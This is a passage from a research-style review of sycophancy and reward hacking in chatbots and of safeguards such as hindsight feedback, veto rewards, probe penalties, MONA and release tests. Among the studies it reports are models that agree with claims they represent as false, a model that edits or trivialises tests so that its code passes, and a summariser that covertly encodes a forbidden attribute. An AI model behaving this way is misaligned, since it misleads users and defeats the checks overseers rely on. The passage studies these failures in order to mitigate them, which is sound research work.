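Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, did this for agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims, and praise. They used sums and simple factual questions that the model could answer correctly. In one example, the user believes that 18 − 12 is 5. In the model's early layers, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a similarity of 0.99 out of 1. By layer 25 this had fallen to 0.07. The similarity between the direction for praise and each of the other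 two stayed below 0.2. Adding any one direction changed the corresponding behaviour and had little effect on the other two, and this pattern held in several models.

These results favour separate habits, since a single mechanism for pleasing people should have made praise and false agreement rise together. But they don't rule out a common aim. An aim of pleasing people could operate earlier in the process and lead to agreement or praise through different mechanisms, just as a person who wants to please can nod or pay a compliment. The test questions also did little to make anyone's approval relevant.

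*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) points to a circuit (a group of connected parts inside a model) that is used in both sycophancy and lying. A model that agrees with a claim it internally represents as false is not making an honest mistake. But the agreement could still be a habit rather than an attempt to win the user's approval, because a model can represent a claim as false without having approval as a goal.

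Measurements taken inside a model can show when it is favouring the user's view. In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), such measurements explained 74% of the variation in how strongly a small reasoning model favoured the user's suggestion at each step, and 48% in an even smaller model. *The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026) compared models' internal beliefs with the explanations they wrote under pressure from a user. Its measure detected sycophantic replies with scores between 0.55 and 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

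Detectors may also miss the cases that matter most, where a model has learned to seek approval without anybody intending it. Wen and colleagues tested a method that had scored 99.3% at recognising a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. On their own model, which had learned to mislead people through ordinary training, the method did no better than chance.

### An aim or a bundle of habits?

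Meta's experiment with hearts offers the most direct evidence from real users' reactions, although Han and colleagues did not design it to answer this question. Their chatbot learned to say goodbye, even in reply to a greeting. This looks like a habit, because a chatbot that was good at predicting users' reactions would be unlikely to predict that a goodbye would please someone who had just said hello.

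Flattery can also arise without any reward for approval. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected. The rate for OLMo 3 7B, an open model, rose from 12% to 32% after DPO training. Only 11 of about 260,000 training examples contained a factual correction from a user, and none of those 11 showed the model accepting a false correction.

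The main cause was the half of the data in which a large model wrote every preferred reply and a small model wrote every rejected one. The large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one, and OLMo apparently learned this difference from replies on unrelated subjects. When the researchers trained OLMo with the labels reversed, it gave in only 0.6% of the time. People's approval didn't determine which replies were labeled as preferred in that half of the data, though their ratings may have shaped the large model earlier.

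*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) places the origin of sycophancy even earlier in training. In three open models, the versions that had only learned to imitate example replies were already at least 92% as sycophantic as the versions that had also gone through preference training. This seems to conflict with the large increase in OLMo 3, but the studies used different measures of sycophancy. Blank and colleagues also found a slight decrease at the same stage in another model, Tülu 3. Both studies make it risky to infer from a chatbot's flattery that it was trained on users' approval, let alone that it seeks approval.

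Different kinds of flattery don't always occur together. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared versions of a model instructed to be more or less sycophantic. The most sycophantic version gave up correct answers most often, but it was about as likely as the version without such instructions to praise work more warmly when the user said they liked it. By contrast, *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) treats open praise and subtler affirmation as signs of one underlying tendency to flatter. If they have separate causes, reducing one may not reduce the other.

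Ordinary feedback can teach a chatbot to agree with users habitually, even when much of the agreement is deserved. Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied users' votes on Chatbot Arena. When a user had made a correct factual claim, the more agreeable reply won 14 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. When the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, the difference was 23 points. The first preference is reasonable, but a chatbot may learn from it that users prefer agreement in general.

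The case for an aim rests more on where training is heading. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that a model relying on habits does badly on tasks for which it hasn't yet learned a suitable one. If the model can work out what would score well on such a task, training will strengthen whatever led it to that answer, and a general aim of scoring well will therefore gain influence with each unfamiliar task. But if training uses only a few kinds of reward, a few habits may be enough. Habits are also faster, because the model doesn't have to reason about its score before replying.

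Programming tasks already provide some evidence for this argument. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to edit the tests when Redwood Research trained it on coding tasks. On one choice of coding style, its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The documents never mentioned the tricks the model had learned, so it had apparently acquired a broader tendency to satisfy the grader. The gap grew much less for a second model, Kimi K2.5, from 2 points to 15.

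For now, habits explain most chatbot flattery better than an aim does, though the evidence for an aim is stronger in models trained hard on automatically scored tasks. A single chatbot can have both. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might rely on habits of satisfying users in ordinary conversation but reason about its grader when programming. Companies now combine these kinds of training in one model, and it is unclear which tendency will prevail when a user asks an agent for both advice and action. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies simpler agents under more than 100 training procedures and notes that researchers know comparatively little about how a sequence of training stages shapes behaviour in new settings.

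Observers can easily mistake the effect of training for an aim. In the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot switched to discouraging users once a judge blocked its lies. Training was still going on, so it may simply have strengthened the next most popular reply, even if the chatbot was not seeking approval. A developer could test this by stopping the training before blocking the lies, then telling the chatbot which replies the judge will reject. If the chatbot still switched to discouraging users, that would be much better evidence that it was seeking approval.

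## Which safeguards help, and at what cost?

Developers can reduce flattery and deception without knowing whether a chatbot seeks approval or has only picked up flattering habits. They can intervene at several points, from when a user reacts to a response to when they decide whether to release a new version.

### Asking after the outcome

People usually rate advice before they know how it turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when the rater sees a predicted outcome first. In its method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a simulated user acts on the chatbot's advice, a language model predicts the result, and the rater then judges the conversation.

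The prediction doesn't have to be accurate to help. Someone who rates at once relies on their own belief about the facts, B(*s* | *o*), which the chatbot's reply can distort. With hindsight, the rating depends instead on

value with hindsight = Σ W(*s*) · G(*s*), summed over every possible state of affairs *s*,

where W(*s*) is the probability that the simulator gives to *s*, and G(*s*) is how good *s* is for the user, given what they decided to do. If the developer keeps the conversation out of the simulator's input, the chatbot can't raise its score just by making the user too hopeful. A poor simulator makes the ratings less accurate, but it doesn't reward lying.

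The main experiment used an online shop. Each customer needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and only the chatbot could see which of three products had it. The true score was −1 for buying an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable purchase, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $800 when a $500 television would have met the need scored 0.625. A larger model simulated the customers and supplied the ratings for training. When it rated conversations immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the true score fell below zero.

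Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two trained chatbots. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
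| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared these two chatbots by immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

A simulator can check whether a television has 8K resolution, but not how an estranged brother will take a message. Training with hindsight also did little to reduce flattery outside shopping tasks. On a general test of sycophancy, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the one trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the one trained with hindsight 0.667.

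A company can instead wait for real outcomes, such as returned goods or cancelled bookings. This is slower, and many things besides the chatbot's advice may affect the outcome. Daily return visits are easy to count but a poor substitute, since people also return to a chatbot that flatters them. Asking a sample of users a month later whether the advice helped would be more informative, though those who answer may not be typical.

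Developers can also ignore reactions whose meaning is unclear. As in Kongsilp's simulated shop, this deals with misread politeness but leaves little feedback to learn from. It also doesn't help when a customer sincerely thanks the chatbot for a booking it never made.

### A minimum standard instead of a sum

When a developer adds up weighted scores, high approval can make up for low quality. Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 0.7 and approval 0.3. A frank reply with a helpfulness of 0.9 and an approval of 0.1 earns 0.66, while a flattering one with scores of 0.6 and 1.0 earns 0.72. A minimum standard prevents this trade:

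R = predicted approval, if helpfulness and safety are both at least 0.8; otherwise R = 0.

If both replies are safe, the flattering one now gets a reward of 0 and the frank one gets 0.1. User approval still determines the choice among acceptable replies, which is useful for matters of taste.

The standard works only as well as the models that enforce it. User approval also still determines the reward for every reply that meets the standard. The veto judges in the experiments by Williams and colleagues had this weakness, because they blocked the worst replies but the chatbot was still rewarded for moving towards them.

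*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to people outside the conversation. Given a message about a conflict, a model lists the people whom the advice could affect and keeps the most relevant. For a researcher who wants to let AI write their conference reviews, these include the people whose papers are under review. The chatbot drafts ten replies, and the model judges whether each person, including the user, would find each reply acceptable. Training then favours replies that everyone accepts over those that anyone vetoes. A veto protects a single affected person better than an average would, because a majority can't outvote them.

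| Test | Before training | After training | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses a stated intention to cause harm | 34.4% | 3.4% | 0% |
| Sides with the user when readers blamed the user | 75.0% | 34.1% | 0% |
| Clears both sides when each tells the same story | 62.9% | 26.6% | 0% |
| Gap from how often people endorse the user in general advice | 17.8 points | 8.0 points | 0 |

These are large improvements, and the method needs no human ratings. But the researchers trained a separate version for each test, on messages like those in the test, so the results don't show how well one chatbot would handle all the tests. The first and last rows also leave out replies that didn't explicitly take a side. Some models began to answer as if they were one of the people affected, complaining of hurt feelings, and needed another round of training to stop.

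The affected people are also simulated, so if the model doesn't recognise a coded insult, none of them will veto it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues didn't combine the method with a reward for users' reactions. A developer who did would have to check that the vetoes still worked as training for approval continued.

### Detecting flattery inside the reward model

Another approach keeps the reward model but subtracts points for sycophancy. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise sycophantic replies as the reward model scored them. If *S* is the probe's score, the new reward is

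R_new = R − λ · *S*.

They set λ so that the penalty varied about three-quarters as much as the original reward between replies to the same request.

To test it, they asked a chatbot to comment on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. The chatbot wrote up to 32 comments on each poem, and they used the reward to pick one. Choosing from more comments made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion with the original reward, but less with the penalty. Because the reward was only used to choose among finished comments, the test doesn't show whether a chatbot trained with the penalty would learn forms of flattery that the probe misses. The penalty proposed by Shapira and colleagues carries the same risk.

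Later work casts doubt on how far probes can go. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on questions they could answer correctly. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred it in 24% to 63% of cases. The researchers then tried to remove the bias by deleting one direction from each model's internal activity. If *h* is the list of numbers that represents the activity and *p* is the direction, with length 1, the corrected list is

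*h*_new = *h* − (*p* · *h*) *p*.

This reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.076 to 0.007 when reward models chose among 64 answers to school maths problems. Accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. The method didn't work for sycophancy, because the researchers couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

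The two results are compatible. Praise for a poem shouldn't depend on whether the user likes it, so the penalty removes little of value. But a user's suggested answer is often correct, so a reward model that ignored it would lose useful evidence. Evidently, a probe can detect agreement more easily than it can tell whether the agreement is justified.

Probes can still be useful in actual reinforcement learning. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used them to teach Google's open model Gemma 3 12B to withdraw or correct invented facts. The probes that supplied the reward read the activity of an unchanged copy of the original model, so the model in training could not raise its score by altering its own internal activity.

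The whole system cut invented facts by 58%. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the trained model inventing less. The rest came from probes that flagged doubtful claims as the model wrote and from the corrections that followed, so a company would have to keep running the probes after release.

Developers can also retrain the reward model. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method that finds irrelevant features the reward model scores highly. It then adds such a feature to the worse of two replies, changing as little else as possible, and trains the reward model to still score the better reply higher. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that correcting for sycophancy during training made a reward model less vulnerable to wrong answers that came with flattery.

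### Correcting a reward with a few expert judgments

Expert comparisons cost too much to replace millions of hearts, but a developer may need only enough to correct the cases in which hearts mislead. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep a faulty reward and learn a correction *g* to add to it:

R_repaired = R_faulty + *g*.

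The developer trains a policy on the faulty reward and asks people to compare its behaviour with that of a trusted older policy. Where people agree with the faulty reward, the method keeps *g* close to zero. Where they disagree, it favours lowering the score of the worse behaviour, because hand-designed rewards usually err by scoring behaviour too highly. The developer then trains on the repaired reward and repeats the process.

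On control tasks designed to provoke reward hacking, this method needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The researchers didn't test it on chatbots, and they used the correct reward to simulate the comparisons, so the simulated raters knew what a good outcome was, whereas real experts may not. A doctor could recognise dangerous advice about epilepsy tablets, but a reviewer who sees only the conversation won't discover that a booking failed.

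Reviewers could compare the replies of a chatbot trained on heart reactions with those of its previous version. They would soon notice if it said goodbye to people who had just said hello, but would be less likely to notice if it misled only 2% of users. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would include about 20 with those users.

### Stopping early and looking less far ahead

The simplest safeguard is to train less. In the earlier example of flattering, frank and off-topic replies, a developer who stopped when real quality peaked would have kept most of the benefit, although flattery would already have doubled. Finding that peak requires a measure of quality that doesn't depend on approval. Developers who lack one can use Meta's limit on win rates as a rough warning sign.

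Stopping early doesn't change what training rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, instead change how far ahead the reward reaches. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours an action partly for the rewards that later actions will bring. MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, scores each action *a* in situation *s* separately:

score = immediate reward(*s*, *a*) + approval(*s*, *a*).

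Approval here means an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what happens. The model can still learn to plan, but only in steps that look sensible to the overseer. It gains nothing from preparing a trick that would succeed later.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program, and earned a reward if the program passed. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that the program could easily pass. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote programs that did better on proper tests.

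In another experiment, a model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning nationality and then decide from the summary alone. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality predicted the right decision. Ordinary training taught the model to signal nationality through the summary's tone. It described the finances favourably for a Welsh applicant whom the data marked for acceptance, and more doubtfully for an otherwise identical English applicant. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality.

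Farquhar and colleagues point out that MONA can't fix sycophancy, because a flattering reply earns its reward in a single step. They also don't recommend it for today's systems, since it lowers performance somewhat and monitoring can still catch most reward gaming.

Scoring each step separately could help when a chatbot gains by changing someone over many messages. In the example of Bob, a system scored this way never shows him the first conspiracy theory, because he dislikes it. But if users rate a whole conversation, the conversation counts as one step, and this safeguard doesn't prevent manipulation within it.

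MONA also conflicts with hindsight feedback. Farquhar and colleagues tried having an unchanged copy of the model make the loan decision from each summary, then scoring the summary on the result. The model in training learned to slant its summaries so that the copy still used nationality. They argue that hindsight feedback could similarly reward long schemes in more capable systems. But for current chatbots, it addresses a failure researchers have already observed, in which users rate a reply highly because it gave them false hope. MONA leaves that incentive in place if the user is the overseer.

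### Using reactions without training on them

A developer can learn from users' reactions without turning them into a reward. Staff could read conversations that users rated thumbs-down, identify the fault, and write a test for it or an example of a better response. The chatbot then learns from the staff's diagnosis instead of the rating itself. OpenAI still considered the thumbs-down informative after the GPT-4o episode, because it usually means something went wrong. But this review is slow, requires staff to read private conversations, and misses faults that users can't see.

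Companies also use reactions to choose between finished versions of a chatbot in A/B tests, which is a weaker form of optimisation for approval. Choosing one of eight versions takes three bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A million messages can supply about 11,000 bits if users put a heart on one in a thousand. Training can use that information to change how the chatbot responds to particular requests and users, while an A/B test can only accept or reject a whole version.

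Repeatedly choosing the version users like most can still make a chatbot more flattering, even if no version is trained on thumbs-up ratings. Suppose eight versions differ at random, and the correlation between flattery and approval across versions is 0.5. The most popular version will on average be 1.42 standard deviations above the mean in approval, and therefore 0.71 above it in flattery. If each release starts from the last winner and the next eight versions vary by as much, ten releases would increase flattery by about seven standard deviations.

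A safer rule is to use A/B tests to reject versions that users dislike, but not to approve new ones. A large rise in user approval would then be a reason to examine a version more closely. Han and colleagues suggested a similar rule for predicted hearts.

### Tests that can stop a release

Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company used its measures of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. In May 2025 it promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to stop a launch. It also committed to blocking launches based on imperfect measurements or testers' judgment, even when A/B results look good, and planned to let volunteers try some versions early.

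OpenAI's promise addresses its mistake in April, but the company itself decides whether it has kept that promise, and the announcement doesn't specify a score that would stop a release. A stated limit would be harder to ignore under commercial pressure.

One test that Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues used would suit this purpose. It gives the chatbot two accounts of the same quarrel, one from each party. A chatbot that finds neither narrator at fault has contradicted itself, so the tester doesn't need to know who was right. Testers should also count how often the chatbot blames both narrators, because otherwise a chatbot that is simply harsh could pass.

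Many models would fail a strict limit based on such measures. In tests published in October 2026, open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones cleared both narrators in 62.9% of quarrels. The leading models that Cheng and colleagues tested also often sided with writers whom readers had blamed.

A chatbot can score well on standard tests and still flatter only certain users, as happened in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. A release test therefore needs to simulate users with different histories and stored notes, including vulnerable users, and give a separate result for each group.

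### What the law reaches

American lawmakers have focused on what chatbots do to children. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide and to remind minors to take breaks. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, a substantial expansion of the state's protections, on 10 September 2026. Operators must now either determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone.

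Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) reports that the bills Newsom signed also limit chatbot sessions. TechSpot's *California bans addictive social media features for children under 16* (2026) adds that they require independent child safety audits.

In *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, Brinsa (2026) describes a New York law, signed on 28 October 2026, that restricts twelve kinds of companion features for users under 18, including flattery, simulated emotions and the use of something a child confided the day before. Brinsa writes that the law can cover general-purpose assistants and that all users get the child's version until they are proven to be adults.

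These provisions regulate how the product behaves but let the developer choose the reward. A company could train a chatbot on heart reactions and then filter out flattery for children, though the filter would have to counteract the training. The New York restrictions would give adults little protection once they had proved their age. Audits might cover more than these provisions do if auditors asked how much weight user approval had in training.

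In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services. They came closer to addressing the training objective, telling providers not to make users' dependence a design goal. Rewarding a chatbot for hours of use would be hard to reconcile with such a rule, but a company could more easily defend a reward for thumbs-up ratings by saying that they measure quality.

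The table matches the safeguards to six failures: flattery, hidden failure, targeting of gameable users, hateful output, poisoned feedback and learned approval-seeking.

| Safeguard | Failures it can reduce | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback after the outcome | Hidden failure, some flattery | An outcome that someone can observe or simulate |
| Minimum helpfulness and safety | Hateful output, some flattery | Models that recognise the fault |
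| Vetoes for affected people | Flattery at others' expense, some hateful output | A realistic simulation of those people |
| Probe penalty | Flattery | A probe that stays accurate during training |
| Expert corrections | Flattery, hateful output; hidden failure if experts see the records | Experts seeing the bad replies |
| Stopping early | All six, weakly | A measure of quality other than approval |
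| MONA | Approval-seeking over many steps | An overseer who can judge each step |
| Reactions used only to find faults | Targeting, poisoning, approval-seeking | Staff time, and releases not chosen by approval |
| Release tests | Flattery, hateful output; targeting if tests include varied users | A limit that the company enforces |
| Current child-safety laws | Flattery of minors | Age checks and enforcement |
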